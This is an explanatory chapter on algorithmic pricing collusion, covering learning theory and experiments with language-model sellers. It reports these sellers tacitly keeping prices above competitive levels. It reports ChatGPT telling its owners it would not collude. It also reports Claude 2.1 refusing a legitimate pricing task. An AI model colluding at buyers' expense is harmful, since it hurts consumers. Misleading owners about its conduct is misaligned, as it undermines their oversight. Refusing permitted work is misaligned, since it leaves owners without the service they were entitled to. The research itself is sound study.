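Assad and colleagues could not observe how the pricing software at the German petrol stations arrives at its prices. Game theory might explain this, but most of its results are about ideal players, who know the market and calculate their best strategy. Those results can fail for software that learns by trial and error, so researchers have begun to prove theorems about the learners themselves. They have proved that some learning rules bring two profit-maximising sellers close to the one-shot Nash price, while others allow much higher prices.

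### What an ideal player has and a learner lacks

The usual reason to expect a Nash equilibrium is that the players know the game and can work out what the others will do. In a market, knowing the game means knowing the demand curve and everybody's costs. A pricing algorithm starts with none of this and has only a record of its own prices and profits, and perhaps of its rivals' prices. Whether it still reaches an equilibrium depends on how it learns.

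Equilibrium theory also assumes that players never deliberately make a losing move, but a learner has to make some in order to explore. Its rivals then see price cuts that are neither defections nor punishments. This is why grim triggers, which punish any price cut forever, never appeared in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

Learning agents can also have less memory than the folk theorem assumes. The theorem lets a strategy depend on everything that has happened since the market opened. A Q-learner that remembers only last period's prices cannot count periods, so it can't follow a rule such as "charge the punishment price for three periods and then go back". *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes agents that erase their records for privacy reasons and so face the same decision repeatedly with no record of having faced it before.

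Finally, game theory takes a player's goals and patience as given, whereas the developer of a learner chooses both. The developer sets the learner's patience through the discount factor, which has a large effect on whether learners collude. If prices change once an hour, a discount factor of 0.95 means that profit a day from now counts for 29 per cent as much as profit now, and hardly any owner is that impatient.

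### Copies and readable code

Standard game theory assumes that players choose independently, but software agents may not, because two owners can run the same agent. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the textbook answer is to defect. But an agent facing its own copy can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

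Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's decision to cooperate is good evidence that its copy will cooperate too, but not under causal decision theory, because the decision doesn't cause the copy to do anything. With these payoffs, an agent that follows evidential decision theory cooperates whenever the other player has more than a two-thirds chance of making the same choice, even if that player isn't an exact copy.

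In the Cournot market from the first section, two evidential copies would each choose the quantity q that maximises (120 − 2q)·q, which is the cartel output of 30 units. They would do so even if they met only once and could not punish each other. Ordinary learners don't seem to do this. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work by Bell and colleagues (2021) in which a common type of Q-learner behaved more like a causal decision theorist, but they also list training methods that produce evidential behaviour.

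Game theory also usually assumes that players may see what a rival did but not the rule that produced it. That assumption fails if programs can read each other's code before acting, because each program's choice can then depend on the other's rule. For example, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. When two owners both submit this program, neither gains by submitting a different one, so they can sustain cooperation even in a game played only once.

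This equilibrium is fragile, because a difference of one line of code leads to defection. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates with 1 per cent probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When it plays itself, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred steps on average, and always in cooperation. A program that always defected against it would get 4 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.03, compared with 3 from cooperating.

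If "cooperate" means charging the monopoly price, these programs form a cartel that needs neither repeated dealings nor a conversation.

An agent that others can simulate also cannot be sure that its current decision is real. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a financial regulator that runs copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange and imposes real fines if they use a banned strategy. An agent that can't tell the simulation from the real exchange may do best to avoid the strategy in both. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should give to being in the simulation. Suppose an agent has an even chance of being simulated once before it acts for real, and otherwise is never simulated. When it faces the decision, one school puts the chance that it is never simulated at 1/2, and another puts it at 1/3.

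These arguments show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that learners will find them. In experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, standard learning algorithms ended up in mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs. Mutual defection between sellers is competition, so buyers would benefit if this result held generally. Theorists use the concept of regret to describe when it does.

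### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the extra profit an agent would have made, in hindsight, under some alternative to its past play. External regret compares its profit with that of the best single price, charged in every period. Swap regret compares it with the best set of replacements, such as "charge 27 every time you charged 30, and leave the rest alone". If the seller charged a₁, a₂, … while its rival charged b₁, b₂, …, and u is its profit in a period, then

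external regret = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

swap regret = max over φ of Σ u(φ(aₜ), bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where φ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price. Internal regret allows only one replacement at a time, but with a finite list of prices it vanishes exactly when swap regret does. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per period shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rival does. Having no swap regret is the stricter standard, since switching to one fixed price is just a rule that replaces every price with the same one.

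The two measures can differ widely in a market from *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, a 2026 paper by Noam Nisan and Emmanuel Zerah. Two sellers with no costs split one unit of demand each period, however high their prices. A seller that charges p when its rival charges r gets a share of 1/(1 + e^(p − r)). The one-shot Nash price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 3 for ten periods and 30 for one, then repeat the cycle. Each earns 10 × 1.5 + 15 = 30 per cycle. The table compares this with what one seller would have earned by charging other prices, given its rival's prices.

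| One seller's prices | Its profit per cycle |
|---|---|
| The cycle itself | 30.0 |
| About 2.7 in every period | 18.2 |
| About 26.75 in every period | 25.8 |
| 26.75 in place of 30, and 3 as before | 40.8 |
| 26.75 in place of 30, and 2.56 in place of 3 | 41.3 |

No fixed price earns as much as the cycle, so the seller has no external regret. A price low enough to win customers in the ten ordinary periods gives up profit in the eleventh, and a price high enough to exploit the eleventh loses nearly all customers in the other ten. But the seller's swap regret is 11.3 per cycle, mostly because it could have undercut the price of 30 and taken 96 per cent of the market in that period.

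Nisan and Zerah use mixtures like this to prove that low external regret does not prevent collusion. For any price above the Nash price, there are learners without external regret that never charge less than that price when they play each other. The proof assumes a market in which buyers cannot decline to buy, and it shows only that such learners exist. One could build them by having each seller follow the eleven-period schedule while its regret stays low and switch to an ordinary algorithm if its regret rises. If two sellers' software happened to contain the same schedule, they would look very much as if they had agreed on it.

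Nisan and Zerah ran two standard no-external-regret algorithms for a million periods in the test market that Calvano and colleagues used, and prices settled at the Nash level.

### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah explain the competitive result by a modest property of many standard algorithms. These algorithms stop charging prices that have almost always done worse than some other price. A price is dominated up to a tolerance d if a single alternative would have earned strictly more in all but a share d of the periods so far. If 1.85 would have earned more than 1.90 in 990 of the first 1,000 periods, then 1.90 is dominated up to a tolerance of 0.01.

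A learner is domination-avoiding if it almost never uses dominated prices in the long run. More precisely, for any share x above zero, there must be a tolerance d above zero such that, whatever its rival does, the learner eventually spends at most a share x of its time on prices dominated up to d.

Many learners meet this weak requirement. They include fictitious play, which plays the best reply to the rival's past mix of prices, and multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards the prices that would have earned the most. Every learner without swap regret also meets it. Earlier work proved competitive results for "mean-based" learners, which avoid any action whose average past payoff is clearly below another's. The new class contains all mean-based learners and others, such as multiplicative weights with a learning rate that declines over time.

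The step from this property to low prices goes through iterated elimination. Take the same market, but let the sellers choose only among the prices 2, 3, 4 and 5. The seller choosing the row earns:

| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 2 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| Charge 3 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 2.64 |
| Charge 4 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 2.92 |
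| Charge 5 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 2.50 |

Charging 4 earns more than charging 5 in every column, so a seller that avoids dominated prices gives up 5. At first, 4 is not dominated, because it is the best reply to a rival charging 5. But once both sellers have nearly stopped charging 5, a seller hardly ever faces a rival that charges 5, and 3 earns more than 4 in every other column, so both sellers give up 4 too. The process stops there because each of the two remaining prices, 3 and 2, is the better reply to itself.

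Nisan and Zerah prove that domination-avoiding learners follow this process in any finite game with any number of players. As the learners abandon each action, the exceptions that protected the next one become rarer. Once those exceptions fall below the tolerance, the learners abandon that action too. In a market with logit demand and two identical sellers, the process removes every price more than two grid steps from the Nash price. Prices in the example are one unit apart, so the guarantee is loose and the price of 3 survives. In Calvano and colleagues' market, where the 15 prices are about 0.04 apart, the process removes every price above roughly 1.55, compared with a monopoly price of 1.925.

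The pricing result requires that both sellers be domination-avoiding, that they have the same costs and equally good products, and that demand stay the same from period to period. It describes only the limit, not how long the learners take to reach it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a time bound for mean-based learners in a simpler market, but with 20 prices the bound guarantees nothing until more than 10¹⁵⁰ periods have passed. Nisan and Zerah's simulated sellers needed fewer than a million, so the size of the bound probably reflects the method of proof more than the algorithms.

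Unfortunately, the theorem also applies when cooperation would be honest and harm nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating in every period, so two domination-avoiding learners will almost always defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a similar problem in which two agents each supply part of a service, and the service's quality is that of the lower-quality part. Each agent's payoff is the service's quality plus a small bonus for supplying the lower-quality part. If both supply quality 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. The only equilibrium is quality zero, where each gets 2, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical self-interested learners to end up there.

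### Why Q-learning escapes the theorem

Nisan and Zerah show that remembering the last prices does not explain why Q-learners collude. They prove that if a seller runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each possible pair of last period's prices, the combined learner is still domination-avoiding.

Unlike a domination-avoiding learner, a Q-learner also values the state a price leads to, so it may keep its price even when a cut would immediately raise its profit. A domination-avoiding learner at the monopoly price in Calvano and colleagues' market would undercut, because that raises its profit for the period from 34 to 41. Such a learner always takes the immediate gain. Nisan and Zerah compare this choice to the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited.

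Q-learners and domination-avoiding learners both consider only their own profit, but only Q-learners can sustain a cartel. The learning rule, rather than selfishness, therefore protects buyers. This protection comes largely from the short-sightedness of domination-avoiding learners, which their owners may not share.

Short-sighted sellers can also fail to be domination-avoiding. The two Q-learners in the earlier two-price example gave no weight to the future, but they got stuck at the high price even though the low price would have earned more in every period. A seller therefore also has to keep finding out what other prices would earn.

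### High prices without threats

Two learners without swap regret end up at competitive prices, but one such learner can help keep prices high if its rival uses another method. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied a market in which the seller with the lower price serves all buyers, and sellers with equal prices split the demand. The sellers have no costs, and buyers purchase the same amount at any price up to a cap of 1, so the monopoly price is 1. The Nash price is close to zero if the allowed prices are close enough together.

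Suppose seller A uses any no-regret algorithm, while seller B draws a random price between 0 and 1 each period, regardless of what A does. If A charges p, it undercuts B with probability 1 − p, so it earns p·(1 − p) on average. This is largest at p = 1/2, and A's algorithm will settle there. A then earns 1/4, B earns 1/8 and buyers pay 3/8 on average.

B can do better with a different distribution, in which the chance of charging more than p is 0.37/p for any p between 0.37 and 1. A then earns about 0.37 at every price in that range, and B needs only a tiny adjustment to make the top of the range slightly better for A than the rest. A ends up charging just under 1. B undercuts it 63 per cent of the time, each seller earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this 0.74 price numerically, with lists of up to 200 prices.

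The proven result is broader but weaker. B may use any method that earns at least what random pricing would. Both sellers then get at least some fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however fine the list of prices. A's share follows from B's. If B earns c per period on average, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the periods. By charging c/2 throughout, A would have won at least half of the business in those periods and earned at least c²/8 per period on average. Since A has no regret, it must earn about that much or more. The guaranteed fractions are tiny, however. If B prices at random, the proof guarantees it about 1 per cent of the monopoly profit.

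If A has no swap regret, the best fixed distribution is also B's best reply among all possible algorithms, up to an error that vanishes over time. A's algorithm is also a best reply to B, so neither owner gains by changing software. This equilibrium conflicts with a common view among economists, including Calvano and colleagues, that sellers sustain high prices either through threats or because one of them fails to optimise. Here both sellers optimise, and B makes no threats because it never responds to anything.

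A's algorithm might still count as a threat. B could raise its profit for a while by always charging slightly less than A, but A's algorithm would soon lower A's price in response, which is why random pricing is B's best choice. Nobody designed A's algorithm to punish a rival, but its ordinary adaptation has a similar effect. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues claim only that neither algorithm explicitly encodes a threat.

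The example also shows a weakness of regret as a measure of how well a seller is doing. B earned 0.37 per period, but it could have earned almost 1 by charging just below A's past prices if those had stayed the same. B therefore has high regret even though it made no mistake, because the calculation treats A's prices as fixed when A would have reacted. Anyone who tests real sellers for collusion by estimating their regret has to deal with this problem.

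The model leaves out costs, any third seller, and buyers who give up when the price gets too high. An extension in the same paper replaces the winner-takes-all rule with logit demand but still does not let buyers leave without buying. The model also lets each seller see the whole distribution from which the other draws its price, which is more than a shop learns by checking its rival's website.

### Q-learners that share a table

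Q-learning is much harder to analyse, and the experiments with it had little theory behind them. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023, final version 2025), Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved that Q-learners can collude in a very small case. The two players remember only the last period and can only cooperate or defect. They also share a single Q-table, a set-up known as self-play.

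The two-price market from the previous section is a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. Each seller earns 34 if both charge the high price and 22 if both charge the low one. If one undercuts, it earns 37 and the other earns 12. With one period of memory, three symmetric strategies are consistent with their own Q-values: always charging the low price, grim trigger, and Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift. Under Pavlov, sellers charge the high price if both charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. A seller that undercuts gains 3 immediately but loses 12 in the next period, when both charge the low price, before both return to the high price. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if the discount factor is above 3/12, or 0.25.

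Bertrand and colleagues proved that learners can get from constant low prices to Pavlov. The key condition is that some of the starting estimates are too optimistic. Let the discount factor be 0.5, and let the table start with these values:

| Last period | Estimate for the low price | Estimate for the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged the low price | 55 | 48 |
| Both charged the high price | 65 | 60 |

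The sellers begin at the low price because its estimated value in their shared table is 55, compared with 48 for the high price. Charging the low price forever is worth only 22/(1 − 0.5) = 44, so its estimate falls. Once it drops below 48, both sellers switch to the high price at the same time because they use the same table.

After a period at the high price, the low price still has the higher estimate in the table, 65 against 60, so the sellers alternate between the two. But alternating is worth only 52 from that point, so the estimate of 65 also falls. Once it drops below 60, both sellers stay at the high price from then on, and the estimate for doing so climbs towards 34/(1 − 0.5) = 68.

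As in the earlier example of faulty learning, neither seller discovers what it would earn by undercutting alone. The outcome here is more robust, because a seller that undercut would earn less. But the sellers never learned the punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Without exploration, they never reach a state in which their prices differed, so the table's rule to charge the low price in that state is unchanged from the start.

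That version of the proof assumes no exploration. In a second theorem, Bertrand and colleagues show that if the exploration probability and learning rate are small enough, the sellers very probably reach either Pavlov or the alternating stage before it. In simulations, cooperation disappeared when the exploration probability was as high as 0.2. Learners that used a neural network instead of the table also reached Pavlov, after first training against an opponent that moved at random.

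The result is compatible with the experiments in which standard learners ended up defecting, because it applies only to certain starting estimates. In this example, the estimate for the high price has to start between 44 and 52 after a low-price period, and between 52 and 68 after a high-price one. Bertrand and colleagues regard the shared table as the main limitation. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which learners with separate tables also cooperated most of the time, but nobody has proved that such learners must cooperate. The proof also doesn't extend to markets with more than two prices. Two shops would come close to sharing a table if they rented their pricing software from one vendor that trained a single model on both shops' sales, but not if each developed its own software.

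## What prices do language models set when told to maximise profit?

A language model can set prices without being trained in the market. Its owner describes the job in plain English, and the model relies on what it learned about selling in its general training. In most experiments so far, language models told to maximise profit have charged more than the one-shot Nash price, often within a few dozen rounds. The difference depends heavily on the model, the wording of the instruction and the competition. Some models price so erratically that they neither compete nor collude.

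### How a language-model seller works

Each round, a program sends the model a message with the owner's instruction, the cost of the product, a table of past prices, sales and profits, and the model's notes from the previous round. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The model itself does not change, so it can learn about the market only from the table and the notes. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested the value of the notes by letting OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices without a competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the notes but in only 6 of 12 without them.

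Unlike a Q-learner, whose objective is a number in its update formula, a language model has to interpret an objective written as a sentence. "Maximise profit in the long run" does not specify how long the long run is, whether rivals will retaliate against a price cut, or whether some profitable actions are off limits. When Fish and colleagues gave the pricing task to Anthropic's Claude 2.1, it refused to continue in two of three runs because its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

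### Two GPT-4 sellers

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 sellers set prices in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used to test Q-learners. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In each round, a seller received both sellers' prices from the previous 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. The sellers were not told the demand formula or that their competitor was also a language model, and they could not exchange messages.

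Fish and colleagues compared two instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different strategies.

The first instruction, the profit wording, repeated that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting wording, encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Each wording had 21 runs, and the results are averages over the last 50 rounds.

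Both wordings led to prices above the Nash level. With the undercutting wording, prices averaged 1.69, almost halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' joint profit came close to the monopoly level.

GPT-4 also reached these prices quickly. In one example from Fish and colleagues, the sellers opened at 1.50 and 3.75, and by the ninth round each charged 1.80. Q-learners in the same market needed hundreds of thousands of periods to do so. Each seller earned 32.7 in the ninth round, and either could have earned about 36.4 by cutting its price to 1.61.

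In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit wording and high reasoning effort. The table compares the 21 GPT-5.2 runs with the GPT-4 runs for which they give exact averages.

| | Average price | Average profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, sooner profit preferred | 1.69 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
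| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly | 1.93 | 33.8 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 with the undercutting wording but earned less. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every round would earn about 32.5 each, so the GPT-5.2 sellers must often have charged different prices from each other or priced above the monopoly level.

### Do the sellers avoid price wars?

Fish and colleagues think GPT-4 kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. They split the plans in its notes into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned price wars. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 per cent of those 221 came from runs with the profit wording.

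A model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices, so Fish and colleagues also edited the notes. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the other notes cannot explain the difference, because the researchers did that in both cases.

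The notes therefore influence prices only slightly. Replacing a sentence about undercutting with one about price wars moves the price by about 0.08, while the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices is 0.45.

Actual retaliation was weaker still. Fish and colleagues estimated how much a seller's price responded to its rival's price in the previous round. With the profit wording, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the seller lowered its next price by about 1 cent. The estimates imply that if the rival kept its price down, the seller's reduction would grow to about 2 cents with the profit wording, but only 0.3 cents with the undercutting wording.

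Responses this small would leave undercutting profitable. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80, and one permanently cuts to 1.70 while the other follows only to 1.78. The first seller then earns 34.5 per round instead of 32.7. The estimates average over routine price movements, and a large, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger response. Still, the estimates suggest that these sellers kept prices high because they expected retaliation, whether or not it would have come.

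### How far wording moves prices

The undercutting wording gave GPT-4 no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh sellers whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, all 20 with each wording answered yes. Prices differed between the wordings even though the goal and the relevant knowledge were the same.

Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders, told to maximise long-run profit, repeatedly competed for an item worth the same to both, where the winner pays its own bid. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both bid the full value and earn nothing. The bidders earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when reminded that higher bids win more often. Each version of the prompt had 12 runs.

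When Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting wording that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, the average price stayed at 1.69 over 12 runs, although the model's plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. However, the model was not told how much better earlier profit is, and a mild preference for it should not stop sellers who could in theory collude with a discount factor as low as 0.39.

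A direct instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025). Two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and told to be patient charged 2.31 on average. When they were also told to avoid collusion, but not how, they charged 1.04, which is barely above cost. Each condition had only five runs. Sellers at that price earn about a tenth of the Nash profit, which also shows how loosely such a model can follow its main objective.

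An owner who asks a model about its intentions may be falsely reassured. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it said it would not.

### Sellers that differ in patience or information

When two copies of one model given the same instruction collude, their similarity may be the reason. Fish and colleagues paired a seller given the profit wording with one given the undercutting wording. Both still charged more than the Nash price, but the seller with the undercutting wording charged less than the other and earned more.

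Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers more systematically. Most of their experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model small enough for a firm to run itself. They stated the discount factor in the instruction, as 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. They repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each.

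| Pair of sellers | Average price, DeepSeek-R1 | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| One sees rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| One large model, one small (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | not tested |

In theory, one short-sighted seller is enough to break up a cartel, because it always takes the immediate gain. The mixed DeepSeek pair nevertheless charged about 10 per cent more than the Nash price. Price leadership can explain much of this without collusion. If the short-sighted seller always makes its best short-run reply, the patient seller earns the most by charging about 1.64, and the short-sighted seller then charges about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one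 1.60.

Unequal information had a similar effect. In the reported run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the better-informed seller eventually settled at 1.55.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between language models is fragile when sellers differ. Their DeepSeek results support this for differences in patience and information, but not in model size. The GPT-5-mini results are less reassuring, because both mixed pairs still charged more than the monopoly price of 1.93. Two sellers that both charge 2.31 earn about 24 each, since so many customers stop buying, but they would earn about 33 each at 2.00. Making the GPT-5-mini sellers different therefore probably lowered prices and raised the sellers' profits.

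Pairing a DeepSeek seller with a trained Q-learner stopped prices from settling within 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. The 1.58 average is no lower than the price in the pair with unequal information, although Keppo and colleagues describe the result as a complete breakdown of collusion.

### More than two sellers

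Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as sellers are added, with five patient DeepSeek sellers charging only 3 per cent above the competitive price. But they measure every market against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. With more sellers, the Nash price is lower and the monopoly price is higher. The table gives both prices, recalculated from the demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Above Nash |
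|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

With three sellers, prices reached the full monopoly level, and with four they were about as high relative to the Nash price as with two. Five sellers never settled on a common price, and their figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so the typical price was higher. Adding a fourth and fifth seller increased competition but did not bring prices down to the Nash level.

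### Four sellers from four companies

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies in a four-seller version of the same market. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its company offered, with reasoning set to the minimum. Lee gave them a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' profit instruction. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. The Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

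| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs (of 20) with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
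| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Given the same instruction in the same market, the models earned anything from near-monopoly profits to less than the Nash profit. In 14 of 20 GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, and in two they fell below cost, so GPT's negative index is not a sign of competition. Gemini's prices were also above the monopoly level in four runs, where all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. These sellers earned less than half the Nash profit, although they described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

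Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding Gemini seemed to raise collusion. Gemini and Claude together reached 0.92, compared with an average of 0.76 in their separate markets. But neither this increase nor the one for Gemini with DeepSeek remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

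Gemini's effect probably comes from its opening price. It opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude always opened at 2.50, the midpoint of the permitted range. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before mostly levelling off. While prices were falling, Gemini and Claude responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering their own prices, compared with only about a fifth afterwards.

This weak response determined which models gained. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high, and its rivals charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Under the demand formula, a seller at 2.00 earns about 16 per cent more than a rival at 2.05. Lee compares this with the economic theory of price leadership, in which the leader bears the cost of a high price and the followers get most of the benefit.

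Lee's results also complicate the price-war explanation. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of rounds and Claude's in only 4 per cent, yet Claude colluded far more successfully. Fish and colleagues' experiment shows that notes about price wars can affect GPT-4's prices, but such notes do not explain why some models collude more than others.

Lee describes similar evidence from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms chose what quantities of two products to sell, and each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival could. Firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market without communicating, each withdrawing from the product that its rival made more cheaply, though some specialisation would also occur under competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) used the same market to test GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. By Lee's account,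 pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Banning collusion in the instruction did not reduce it there, unlike in Keppo and colleagues' test with GPT-5-mini.

### The software around the model

An owner also decides what information the model sees and how often it sets a price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied these choices in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the Nash price is close to cost. Most conventional learning algorithms priced competitively in this market. Excluding one exceptional algorithm, prices had reached the competitive region in 20 of 21 pairings after ten million periods.

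Language models kept prices high in this market when, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, they chose one price per round using a full history that included the rival's prices. They moved towards competitive prices under a cheaper arrangement, in which the model received only a summary of past results and updated its pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. The model gave a probability for each possible price, and a program used these probabilities to draw prices at random. Bichler and colleagues attribute the difference to the arrangement as a whole. Sellers with a full history can easily recognise and maintain a shared high price, whereas a model given only a summary becomes less likely to choose a high price again after it fails.

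Two sellers that were set up differently could also keep prices above cost without settling on a common price. One repeatedly returned to the highest permitted price, and the other learned to charge slightly less. The first occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers back. An auditor who looked only at the model and its instruction would miss the cause of these differences.

### Inconsistent play

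Other studies have found behaviour similar to GPT-5-nano's drifting prices. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, cite several in which popular models behaved more as if they were acting at random than following a strategy. They think the models can solve the optimisation problem but are unsure which problem to solve.

Their own experiments, mainly with Google's Gemini Pro, support this. The agents competed in a Cournot market and in a game where they bid for shares of a network's capacity. They reached the Nash equilibrium when told to maximise their payoff for the current round only. When told to maximise their total over a stated number of rounds, they changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. When the instruction did not state the number of rounds, their play became unstable, switching between short-sighted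 and long-sighted behaviour. Owners who ask for "profit" without a time horizon also leave it unclear how far ahead the agent should look.

Yao and colleagues also got the agents to cooperate, but they did so by instructing them to signal with a low bid, match a rival that bids low and punish one that does not. This result shows that the model can follow a collusive plan, but not that it would come up with one.

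To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues fitted an objective that adds two terms to the agent's own payoff. One gives weight to the other agents' payoffs, and the other penalises actions that differ from theirs. The agents acted as if their objective were not purely self-regarding, although their instruction was. However, the fitted weight on others' payoffs falls almost to zero after a rival deviates, and it shrinks steadily as the last round approaches. An agent that really cared about its rivals would have no reason to stop in the last round. The pattern looks more like self-interested cooperation, which benefits an agent only while future rounds remain.

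### Are the high prices an artefact of the laboratory?

These markets are small and simple, and most of the experiments began with identical sellers. Prices still stayed above the Nash level when Fish and colleagues gave one seller a better product or made demand fluctuate, and many of Lee's mixed markets were as collusive as the single-model ones. High prices also appeared with four sellers and in Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market. In the auctions, where the language models were the buyers, one of the two wordings led them to bid low at the auctioneer's expense.

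A harder objection is that a model could look like a near-perfect colluder just by doubling its cost, a common rule of thumb in retail, because each unit in the test market costs 1 and the monopoly price is close to 2. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10, but this does not rule out a doubling rule, because the monopoly price remains about twice the cost. Keppo and colleagues provide better evidence that the DeepSeek model was not just applying a fixed markup, since their short-sighted sellers charged 1.47 while patient sellers using the same model in the same market charged 1.80. Habit remains a plausible partial explanation for the prices set by Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers, which always opened at the same round number and rarely changed their prices after the first 30 rounds.

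None of this shows what happens in real shops, where costs change, competitors enter and leave, and a manager may override the software. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data because firms only recently began using language models for pricing.

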